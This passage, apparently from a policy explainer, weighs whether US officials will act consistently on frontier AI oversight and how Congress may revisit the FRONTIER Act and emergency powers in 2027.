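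The hardest disagreement to settle with evidence is whether the government will behave consistently. People who blame missing rules for what happened in June will want Congress to write some, while those who blame a feud will expect officials to find a way around any rule and may prefer private auditors or a court. The past year partly supports both views. Officials acted without published criteria, but they also reversed themselves twice over British testers within a few weeks, which better criteria might not have prevented.

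Congress will probably return to these proposals in 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead with her version of the FRONTIER Act without its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes by December 1. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers, but not enough seats to override a veto from a president who has said he prefers self-policing. The July text would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, who signed the letter to Anthropic, so supporters of that text have to believe that a written definition of catastrophic risk would have made him act differently.
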